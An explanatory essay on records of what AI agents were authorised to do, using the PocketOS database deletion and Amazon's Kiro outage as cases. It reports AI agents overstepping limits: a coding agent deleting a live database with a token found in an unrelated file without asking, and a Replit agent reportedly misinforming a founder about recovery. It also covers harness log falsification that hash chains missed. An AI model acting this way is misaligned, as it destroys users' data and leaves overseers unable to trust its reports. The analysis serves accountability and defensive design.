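# AI agents that deploy code and move money without a neutral record of what they were authorised to do

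## What a record of an agent's authority is, and what makes it neutral

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions in other systems, such as purchases, money transfers or code changes, without a person approving each step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task. The operator is the company that runs the agent and its surrounding software, and may also be the principal. Delegated authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do, within limits on task, amount, time and counterparty. After a loss, the companies involved can usually prove that the act took place, but it is often much harder to prove that the principal permitted it, because nobody without a stake in the answer recorded the permission.

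Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer can show an order placed through the user's account, the company that provides the agent can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

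Comparing the provider's file with the charge settles the matter only for someone already willing to believe the provider. The retailer cannot tell whether the stored instruction belonged to this order or to another task on the same day, whether the user later told the agent to go ahead, or whether anyone edited the file after the complaint. Even matching the files takes work because, as Luitel points out, the retailer may recognise the agent's provider without identifying the particular agent, and the payment service may list the same customer under a different label.

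### Action records, authority records and access tokens

The retailer and the payment service hold action records, which are evidence of what the agent did. Settling the dispute requires an authority record, which is evidence of the permission in force when the agent acted. Ordinary logging produces many action records but very few authority records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a log entry that reads "payment executed" with no clear link to anyone's intent or approval. The paper is a work in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

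*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that the validity of delegated authority depends on four facts: someone had granted it, nobody had revoked it, the act fell within it, and it was still in force at that instant. A plain log of acts shows that the agent used some authority but not the state of that authority, and protecting the log against tampering does not add the missing facts. Janssen reasons from constructed cases, and the reasoning seems convincing at least in the case of the shirt. Janssen also proposes an experiment in which panels of experts would try to answer such questions from less and more detailed records, but it has no results yet.

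A logged confirmation is easy to mistake for a record of authority. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a teaching case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface, under the user's account. The firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no grant covering the email. The firm's policy requires such a grant, so the email broke it, though Zhao notes that the user may still have meant to send the email. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao calls this case "undecidable" because a grant may have existed even though it is missing from the surviving files.

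The word "allowed" can also mislead, because it can mean either technically possible or permitted by the principal. A credential is data that a system accepts as proof that the holder may enter or act, and its scope is the set of actions it technically allows. That scope may be much wider than the permission the principal gave. In Zhao's case, the agent can email any address, although its task involves one outside lawyer.

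Online accounts often work in the same way. Many websites use OAuth, a standard protocol that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token, a credential it presents when it makes a request. Suppose the user connected the agent to the retailer weeks ago and approved both searching and ordering. Today the user tells the agent to search but not to buy. The agent goes to the checkout anyway and presents its token. Today's restriction never left the agent provider's own system, so the retailer's system, working as designed, finds the token valid and accepts the order.

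The account history does not help much either. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic study of who should control agents inside user accounts, defines this kind of delegation as revocable, limited in scope and "identity-preserving". Identity-preserving means that the agent represents the user and exercises privileges the user already holds, without becoming a new account owner. Any order in the account is therefore the user's order, whoever or whatever placed it.

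### What a sufficient record contains

Several recent designs would have companies record some of the same information. The table combines the fields proposed by Luitel, by Kühlewind and Birkholz, and in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), and fills them in for the shirt example.

| Item | In the shirt case |
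|---|---|
| Principal | The user's authenticated account |
| Agent | The particular agent that received the task, beyond its provider's name |
| Task | The user's original words, and a reference number unique to this job |
| Limits | Under $30, search only, no purchase |
| Time | When the user gave the authority, when it ends (say, after 15 minutes of searching), and when the agent acted |
| Onward delegation | None: the agent may not pass purchasing power to another agent |
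| Rule checked | "No purchase", as applied at the checkout |
| Act | An attempted order, with the item, price and retailer |
| Outcome | Refused, or accepted and charged |

The limits are harder to record than they seem because they start as a sentence in ordinary language, which software has to turn into a rule that other companies' systems can apply. Luitel proposes that the provider keep both versions, so that an investigator can later compare them, and that the user approve the rule before the agent starts. Without that approval, the provider might accurately record a rule that mistranslates the original sentence and that the user never saw.

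A record of authority needs to cover onward delegation because agents pass tasks to other agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. If the record names only the last agent to act, the user cannot tell which of the three went wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* therefore puts the complete chain of delegation into every record.

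Authority also changes while an agent is working. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate entry for each change, listing the old permission, the new one, the trigger and the person or system responsible. In their sample, a user's approval at 10:02 turns permission to read a calendar into permission to read and write it. An agent with only that permission would exceed its authority by adding an appointment at 10:01, but not at 10:03. A log of appointments alone would not show that the permission had changed.

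The record should also include refused attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or worked around a rule. The paper also proves that if a record omits a field needed to decide whether an agent complied with a rule, no number of other entries can make up for it.

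### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Suppose the agent's provider runs the sentence "search only, no purchase" through a hash function and gets a string of characters beginning 7c1e. If someone changes "no" to "one", the function produces an unrelated string, beginning b04d. (Both values are invented.) A retailer that kept only the first fingerprint could check any sentence the provider later produced by hashing it and comparing the results. This works only if the provider cannot change the stored fingerprint. Otherwise it could alter the sentence and replace the fingerprint with one that matches.

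A digital signature shows who signed a piece of data and whether the data have changed since. The signer marks the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. In Luitel's design, the provider signs a record that links the account, the agent and the task, and the retailer and payment service can both verify it. (Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed statements of what an agent may buy, called mandates.) The provider's signature proves that the provider vouched for the rule, but not that the user agreed to it. The provider could also sign a different version later, so someone else needs to have kept a copy of the original, or at least its fingerprint, from when it was signed.

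Hashes can also link a record of what an agent was authorised to do with a record of what it did. Another draft submitted to the IETF pairs a permit with a closure record. The permit is tied to the request authorised before the agent sends it, and the closure record refers to the hash of the request actually sent. If the two requests differ, the agent sent something it did not have permission to send.

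A record is tamper-evident if a later change to it leaves a detectable trace. This protects an entry only after it is written and doesn't show that the entry was accurate. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on a harness, the software that calls tools on a model's behalf and logs the run. The researchers gave the log a hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before, and then made the harness falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Nian and colleagues rank log integrity from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed, which puts this log one step from the top.

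### Who keeps the record

A record is neutral if no party with a stake in the dispute can write, alter or withhold anything alone without others being able to detect it. Even a sound log doesn't help a user whose opponent keeps it and declines to produce it. Neutrality also depends on who can read the record, and giving everyone full access could expose private conversations and commercial secrets. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests showing an auditor policy versions and the scope of credentials, and showing an affected person only the action involving them, its claimed basis, the provider responsible and the available remedy.

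The agent is the worst of the possible keepers of this record. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the running software itself wrote. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the last partial credit, but no human checked this property, so the exact count deserves some caution. Such records can also be wrong without any dishonesty. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, saved records that lacked tool calls the model had made. Careful readers also miss many alterations. When Dai and colleagues planted some, the best of their AI examiners noticed about half, and human readers,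 by majority vote, noticed 37%.

A record is more neutral when the operator keeps it in a system the agent cannot alter. In Zhao's case, the firm's mail gateway shows four emails but the agent's signed log shows three, and only comparing the two reveals the fourth. Zhao treats logs written by other teams' systems as independent, which is reasonable when a firm is checking its own agent. A customer in a dispute with the firm has less reason to accept that, because the agent log, the grant log and the gateway log all come from the firm.

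A log kept by the principal has the same problem, because the principal could alter it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that keeps a tamper-evident record of agents' actions on the user's own computer. The program protects the log against the agents, but Zhang acknowledges that it does not currently protect against a person with full control of the machine, who could stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the log. This hardly matters when the user only wants to find out what an agent did, but it matters a good deal when the user has to convince a retailer of it.

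The counterparty, here the retailer or the payment service, ranks above both. It receives the agent's request directly, so it can record the request as it arrived, whatever the agent later reports. Because it also has money at stake, its log deserves most trust where it agrees with an opponent's log or goes against the counterparty's own interest. The counterparty may never have received the permission, however, in which case its log can't show what the agent was authorised to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture offers no remedy when a service refuses to record what happened at its boundary.

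An independent third party has no such interest in the outcome, and the experimental evidence for a second writer is strong. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness and compared it with the harness's own record, looking for entries missing from either one. On runs for which they had fixed every rule beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests involved coding tasks in a controlled environment, and the ledger covered what passed between harness and model. They show that an outsider can check a record of actions, but are much weaker evidence that one can check whether a user gave permission. An outside keeper may also depend on the operator for its fees, or collude with it. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore do not consider any single public log service sufficient, and would register records with several where the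 risk justifies it.

A public authority is probably the most neutral keeper of the record, since it usually has no commercial stake and may be able to compel others to produce evidence. It is also the keeper furthest from the event, and will mostly hold what other parties choose or are obliged to send. It is less neutral when it is itself a party to the matter. If an agent submits a benefits appeal, for example, the agency deciding the appeal is the counterparty.

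For a purchase, having several companies keep records looks more realistic than relying on any single record keeper. Luitel proposes that each company keep its own tamper-evident record with the same task reference attached, so that if one company altered its record, it would conflict with the others. This would still fail if all the companies colluded.

### Checking before the act

A record of an agent's authority prevents an act only if some system checks the record first and can refuse the act. Kühlewind and Birkholz design their architecture to establish afterwards what happened, and leave live enforcement out of scope. In Luitel's design, the retailer verifies the signed authorisation at checkout, compares the proposed purchase with it and refuses the order if buying was not authorised, even if the access token would have allowed it. The user then receives a plain-language receipt explaining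 the refusal.

Checking and recording an agent's actions seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checked actions before they ran and kept tamper-evident records of them. Getting separate companies to accept one another's authorisations looks harder than keeping the delay short, because each company has its own identifiers, way of expressing permissions and rules on how long to keep data. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would require certain agents to keep records of their actions, but Luitel notes that it would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across companies.

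### Six questions for any case

When an agent has caused a loss, or might have, six questions bring out what the parties can prove:

1. What authority did the principal give the agent, and where did anyone write it down?
2. What did anyone record of the act?
3. Who held the record?
4. Could the holder change it?
5. Who could read it, and when?
6. Who bore the loss?

The other five answers do not settle the last question, because the law may assign the loss regardless of what the principal told the agent. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis of US rules, explains that once a consumer has handed over credentials so that an agent can make payments, the law presumes that electronic transfers from the consumer's accounts are authorised, even if the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. If that rule covered the shirt payment, a flawless record of "do not buy"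 might do little to help the user against the bank. It could help considerably more against the agent's provider, and Goodwin sees the greater legal risk in disputes of that kind.

For US card payments, however, *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the card issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first. The issuer may then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant can produce sufficient evidence that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated. The analysis describes how a merchant could prove this when an agent made the payment as a still emerging question. The retailer in the shirt case may therefore need the authority record more than anyone, but the agent's provider has the only copy.

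## A coding agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on the company's code deleted the live production database that its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS and Railway both say that nobody had asked for the deletion. Railway's system carried it out because the agent presented a valid token, and the system had no way to check what PocketOS had created that token for.

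### The deletion and the recovery

Most of the detail comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who described the incident on X the following day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway. It found the Railway access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent a single command to delete the volume, which held the production database. Crane puts the time at nine seconds but doesn't say exactly what he measured.

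Crane contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. The newest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old, so the company restored it and resumed service with large gaps in its data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

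Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours. But Crane wrote in his post that Railway had gone 30 hours without telling him whether it could recover the data, and that PocketOS was already running on the old backup by then. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered everything. The complete outage may therefore have been shorter than 30 hours, while the gaps in the records lasted up to about three days.

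### What other parties confirmed

After the recovery, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It reproduces the command that Crane published and confirms that Railway's system accepted it. On other points, the two accounts differ or only one gives any information.

| Detail | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
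| Where the agent found the token | In a file unrelated to its task | On the user's own machine |
| What the token was for | Adding and removing web domains | Gives its scope (the whole account), but no purpose |
| Duration | Nine seconds | No figure |
| The backups | Deleted along with the volume | Appeared unavailable in the dashboard; Railway recovered the data |
| Whether anyone asked for the deletion | No | No |

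Railway's agreement on the last point is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Abdelwahab was probably relying on Crane for what the agent had been doing. Railway's system received a request to delete a volume and would not have seen the agent's conversation with PocketOS.

The recovery is better supported. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report, attributes it to both companies, and Railway also confirmed it in an email to Live Science, cited in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Cursor and Anthropic could have explained the most about the agent's behaviour, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic to reply. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry on the case, but it summarises press reports and adds no independent evidence.

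The disagreement about backups comes partly from how Railway stores them. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concluded that his were gone. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who set up none of their own. The agent's command also affected the backups attached to the volume, which made them look unavailable. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

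### A valid token with no stated purpose

The agent's command contained the address of Railway's system, the token, and an instruction to delete a volume by its identification number. It had no field for the task, the agent's identity or a reason. Railway's system checked the token and ran the instruction, as it would have for an engineer or an automated script. Railway had designed it to work this way, and Abdelwahab notes that customers' scripts had long depended on this behaviour.

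Crane says that PocketOS created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The token covered everything in the account and had, in Abdelwahab's words, "the maximum access possible". Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any written record of what it was meant to be used for.

The two men disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed, although Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both seem to overstate their case. Railway's documentation page *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for a single environment within one project, so Crane is wrong that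 customers could not limit a token to an environment. But none of these options restricts a token to one kind of action, such as managing domains.

A token limited to staging would probably have kept the agent away from the live database. But it would not have done the job PocketOS wanted if the domains belonged to the live service, and a token for the live environment might have left the live storage exposed. The agent later said it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. If they did, even a staging token might have given the agent access to it.

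Customers had already asked for limits by type of action. In the Railway forum thread *API token read only access*, mariocodesforfun asked whether a token could be limited to reading data. The answer was that tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them, so a customer could invite a user with a more limited role and give that user the token. Another participant later asked for a read-only token for work with AI agents.

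Railway does have one arrangement that resembles an authority record. When an outside application requests access through OAuth, the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share, according to Railway's *Scopes and User Consent*. Railway records this consent and can check later requests against it. But this record, too, covers only what the application can access and at what level, not the task it was given.

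The gap seems to have remained after the incident. In August 2026 Railway was offering the same list of token types and advising customers to choose the narrowest one that would do the job. Railway's *Access Groups* describes a feature that limits which projects a team's members can open, and notes that turning it on does not change what a workspace token can reach.

### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and should have asked first. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presents the answer as proof that the agent knowingly broke its rules. Futurism cautioned that his account is not wholly reliable because it depends heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

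Some of the agent's confession is easy to check against other evidence. Anyone with the saved conversation could confirm the sentence "you never asked me to delete anything". The confession also quotes safety rules, which Crane says are consistent with Cursor's published instructions to its models and with PocketOS's own project rules. In both cases the proof would be the conversation or the rules, and the confession is only useful for locating it.

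The claim that the agent guessed is much harder to check, because it is a claim about what caused the act. A language model produces text from patterns in its training data and from the text it is given. When Crane asked his question, that text presumably included the task, the rules, the command and some indication of the damage. The model produced an answer that fitted this text, but it had no log of its earlier computation to draw on. A different model, given the same conversation, could probably have written much the same confession without having deleted anything. Live Science adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, meaning they produce what is likely to please the user. An apology to a founder who had just lost his database would fit that tendency.

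The explanation may still be correct, but the confession isn't enough to establish that. An agent that mistook the volume for test storage might well have sent this command. So might one that had learned to clear storage from examples in its training, without any real belief about which environment it was in. The difference could affect who was at fault. If the agent misread how Railway separates environments, clearer labels from Railway might have prevented the deletion. If it was going to delete something whatever the labels showed, the controls in Cursor matter more.

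The confession is also unreliable about the rules. One rule it quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had instead sent a web request to a hosting company. In the confession, the agent argues that it still broke the rule because deleting a volume is far worse than the examples the rule gives. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but an investigator who copied the confession into a report would record a breach of a rule whose wording doesn't cover what the agent did.

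Any records Cursor saved while the agent was working would be better evidence, including the files it opened, the commands it ran, and the text the model produced before the deletion. They could show, for example, whether the agent ever looked up which environment the volume belonged to. They would be more convincing if someone other than Cursor had kept them.

An incident in July 2025 raised a similar problem. According to danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, an agent from Replit, which offers an AI tool for building software, destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent reportedly also misinformed the founder about whether the data could be restored. If that report is right, it is a clearer warning than the PocketOS confession, because whether a usable backup exists depends on the hosting company's systems,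 and somebody can test the agent's claim by trying to restore one.

People also get this wrong. Crane inferred from what he could see that his recent backups no longer existed. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway employee had told another customer that a deletion made by the same command was immediate and permanent. Crane and the employee could both cite documentation that supported them, but an agent's statement may have no support at all.

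### Whether access control would have been enough

Several commentators saw the deletion as an ordinary security failure in which the AI was incidental. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, argues that a token able to manage domains and delete live storage should never have existed, whoever used it, and points out that Stripe, GitHub and Cloudflare let customers set detailed limits on what a token can do. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) quotes Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, as saying that the agent "guessed wrong with root access". Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), written for the database company Prisma, describes such disasters as failures of tools and not of agents.

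Companies that sell security or database products stand to gain from that diagnosis. But Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code, now with agentic AI* also partly blames a decision to give the agent access to production. By Crane's account, this is a little unfair, because PocketOS had left a token where the agent could find it but hadn't realised how powerful the token was.

The best evidence for the objection is the other customer's case. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start on 13 April because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted one with the same command that the PocketOS agent later used, and that volume turned out to hold the live data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. The customer presumably had the right to delete volumes, so a record of authority would have shown a valid permission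 and the deletion would have gone ahead.

A delay before deletion would have helped both customers, and it works without anyone knowing who had permission to do what. When someone deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data and emailed a link for restoring it. Commands sent directly to Railway's system skipped that wait, but Railway extended it to them after the PocketOS incident. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, so under the new rule he could probably have reversed it the same afternoon.

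The objection is largely right about the loss of data at PocketOS. A token restricted to domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible. Both are simpler than a new system of records, which would be hard to justify by this accident alone.

The objection is weaker when an agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job. Suppose PocketOS asks an agent to clear out unused test storage. The agent needs a token that can delete staging volumes, and that token can delete a volume a colleague is using as easily as an abandoned one. The token's scope was fixed when somebody created it, but the volumes PocketOS wants deleted depend on the task. A 48-hour delay protects against deleting the wrong volume if the colleague notices in time. It offers less protection when the agent's action takes effect in somebody else's system, such as sending an email or paying a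 supplier.

A token with narrow permissions is also a crude authority record. If Railway had offered one limited to domains, its system would have held a record of what PocketOS permitted and checked every request against it. People who want better access control and people who want authority records therefore agree on more than they seem to. They disagree about how much the record needs to contain and whether anyone should keep it for use in a later dispute.

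### What an authority record would have changed

If PocketOS had given Railway a signed record allowing this agent only to change settings in staging until the end of the day, Railway would have found no permission for the command to delete a volume and refused it. The database would have survived, and the agent would have had to report the problem or try something else.

This works only if Railway requires such a record for every deletion. Its system accepted the token from whoever presented it, and the command did not identify its sender as an agent. If Railway checked records only for software that identified itself as an agent, the same agent could have sent the old token without a record and passed for an ordinary script. Requiring a record from everyone would prevent this, but would also stop customers' existing scripts from deleting storage until somebody updated them. Attaching the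 purpose to the token when PocketOS created it would be less disruptive, and would have been enough in this case.

It also matters whether the limits list permitted or prohibited actions. A list of permitted actions would have blocked the deletion because deletion would not have been on it. A list of prohibited actions might only have repeated the rule about git commands, which would have let the request through. If the record had allowed the agent to delete storage in staging, Railway would also have needed to check which environment the volume belonged to, which it is much better placed to do than an agent that is guessing.

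Crane proposes that destructive commands should need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as approval by text message or email. This would in effect create a new record, at the time of the deletion, that a person agreed to delete that particular volume. He also suggests making the sender type the volume's name. That might stop a hurried engineer, but an agent that can supply the volume's ID number can presumably supply its name.

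Cursor could also have made the check before the command left PocketOS's machine. According to documentation Crane quotes, Cursor has "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands harmful to production. He also reports that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite being explicitly told to stop. He concludes that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", which seems right. He does not say in his post whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking him, and Cursor's share of the blame could depend a good deal on that.

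If nobody had checked the record, Railway would still have deleted the volume and the rental businesses would have had the same problems that Saturday, so the record would have been useful only afterwards. At present, the claim that PocketOS created the token for domains rests on Crane's word. A note of the token's purpose, stored with Railway on the day he created it, would be dated evidence that PocketOS could not later rewrite. A record of the task and the rules in force could help PocketOS show Cursor that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

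Such a record would help PocketOS less in a dispute with Railway. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database", so the two companies already agree that the act was unauthorised. They could still argue about who should have prevented it. The simplified code that Abdelwahab had published earlier for Railway's delayed deletions identifies the volume and the user but has no field for a task or an agent. Adding those fields would make a later investigation easier, but would not settle whether Railway should have warned PocketOS about the token's scope.

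Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Neither he nor Abdelwahab mentioned compensation in their posts. PocketOS and the rental businesses suffered the immediate harm, though the rental businesses had not chosen the agent, the token or the hosting company.

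## A disputed cause for a cloud outage: Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, lost access to Cost Explorer in part of mainland China. The tool shows customers what they spend on AWS. An Amazon engineer had been working with Kiro, a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025 and sells to other companies. Nobody outside Amazon knows what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whereas in the PocketOS case the customer and the hosting company agreed that nobody had asked for the deletion.

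### The two accounts

The Financial Times made the outage public in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of servers, databases and settings that a piece of software runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

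Amazon replied on its corporate website within about a day. It blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", for what it called a brief interruption. In the post, Amazon confirmed that the outage affected Cost Explorer in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Financial Times also reports this change, along with staff training. A fuller statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* places the outage in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

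Only the newspaper's sources say the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon objected to other parts of the report but not to that figure, which makes it more credible but doesn't confirm it. In its post, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything.

The scale of the outage is also uncertain. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that "one of 39 regions" understates it, because Cost Explorer failed throughout the separate part of AWS that serves mainland China. Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and knows Cost Explorer well, but he cites no source for this claim.

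The Financial Times also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its post that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. Amazon therefore disputes where in the company the outage happened, but has not denied that there was one.

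### Why they disagree about the cause

In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a time. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If Kiro did delete the environment, a narrower role would have stopped it, so Amazon is probably right that the permissions were a cause. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and that the outages were foreseeable. The employee may be right too, because the outage also required a decision to delete the environment, and by this account the engineers had left that decision to the agent.

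Amazon adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. A person with that role could certainly have deleted the environment, but we don't know whether one would have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but published no figures. However, AWS warns customers on its own security blog that developers' roles are often broad because people are expected to use judgement, and that an agent inheriting such a role "operates without that judgment at machine speed".

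Amazon's account also does not explain why Kiro's authorisation step failed to stop the deletion. The company says that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before taking any action. An overly broad role affects only which commands AWS will accept, and the authorisation step comes before Kiro sends any command.

If the engineer saw the question and approved the plan, the engineer authorised the deletion, and "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer had instead set Kiro to work without asking for approval, what was authorised depends on the original instruction. A request to repair a small fault would hardly include permission to delete the whole environment. The employee's remark about a lack of intervention fits this second possibility better, but it covered two outages, and the employee may never have seen the engineer's session with Kiro.

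### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anyone can install Kiro and see whether it asks before acting. Customers in the affected region could have noticed that Cost Explorer wasn't working, although Amazon says none of them contacted it about the interruption. Amazon holds the evidence about the engineer's role, the instruction, Kiro's settings and any approval. It wrote an internal review of the outage but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

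Amazon was the principal and the operator, and it made the agent, owned the cloud and kept the logs. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation based on permissions. The newspaper's sources may also have had motives. Some employees were sceptical of the AI tools, and the company was tracking whether 80% of its developers used AI for coding at least once a week.

A dispute in March 2026 shows why it matters who keeps the documents. After several outages of its retail website, Amazon prepared a document for an internal meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a report by the Financial Times, which had seen two versions of the document. According to the newspaper, the original listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an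 AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Whoever removed the reference may have been correcting a mistake, but without the leak, outsiders would not have known about the removal.

The March reports also made it unclear which review rules Amazon had introduced. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, but it confirms that AWS adopted peer review, a separate measure, after December.

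### From an instruction to a live system

Amazon's internal records may be much better than anything it has published, but the records companies normally keep of software changes don't cover the point in dispute.

In an invented example, an engineer at a payroll company tells a coding agent on Thursday to fix an error in how the software rounds overtime pay. The engineer adds that the fix should go on the test system only, because nothing may change on the live system until Friday's pay run finishes. The table follows this change through the usual steps.

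| Step | What the company normally records | Under whose name | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The conversation, in the agent's own history | The engineer | A copy that the company's other systems can check |
| Edit | The changed files, and perhaps the agent's commands | The engineer's user account | A lasting distinction between the agent's edits and the engineer's |
| Commit (saving the change to the shared code) | The exact change, the time and a short message | Usually the engineer | The full instruction |
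| Review | The comments, the approval and the version approved | The reviewer | Whether the reviewer knew about the limit |
| Automated tests | The version tested and the results | An automated service | Any test of permission |
| Deployment (installing the new version) | The version, the destination and the time | The engineer or an automated service | Whether this task allowed that destination |
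| Cloud activity log | The requests made to the cloud provider | The engineer's role | The instruction, its limits and often the agent's involvement |

The name on a commit does not reliably show whether an engineer or an agent wrote the change. Git takes the author's name from settings on the machine, so an agent working on an engineer's machine will usually commit under the engineer's name. Some agents add a line that lists them as co-author, but anyone can delete it. The engineer can also sign commits with a secret key, but if the agent can use that key, the signature will be valid whichever of them wrote the change.

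Many companies also link each commit to a ticket, a numbered entry in a task list. A ticket is probably the closest thing to an authority record in this sequence, but it would help only if the engineer had copied the restriction into it, and people can usually edit tickets afterwards.

An agent with an engineer's permissions can also skip most of these steps. It may be able to delete an environment with a single command to the cloud provider, with no commit, review or test. Quinn writes that Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a template, but again gives no source. If Kiro sent its command directly, the cloud activity log may be the main record of what it did.

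### Agents' actions under an employee's name

AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists what an entry in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records about whoever made a request. For someone using a temporary role, this can include the role, the session's name and start time, and whether the user logged in with multi-factor authentication. This part of the entry has no field for the instructions the requester was given or the limits on them.

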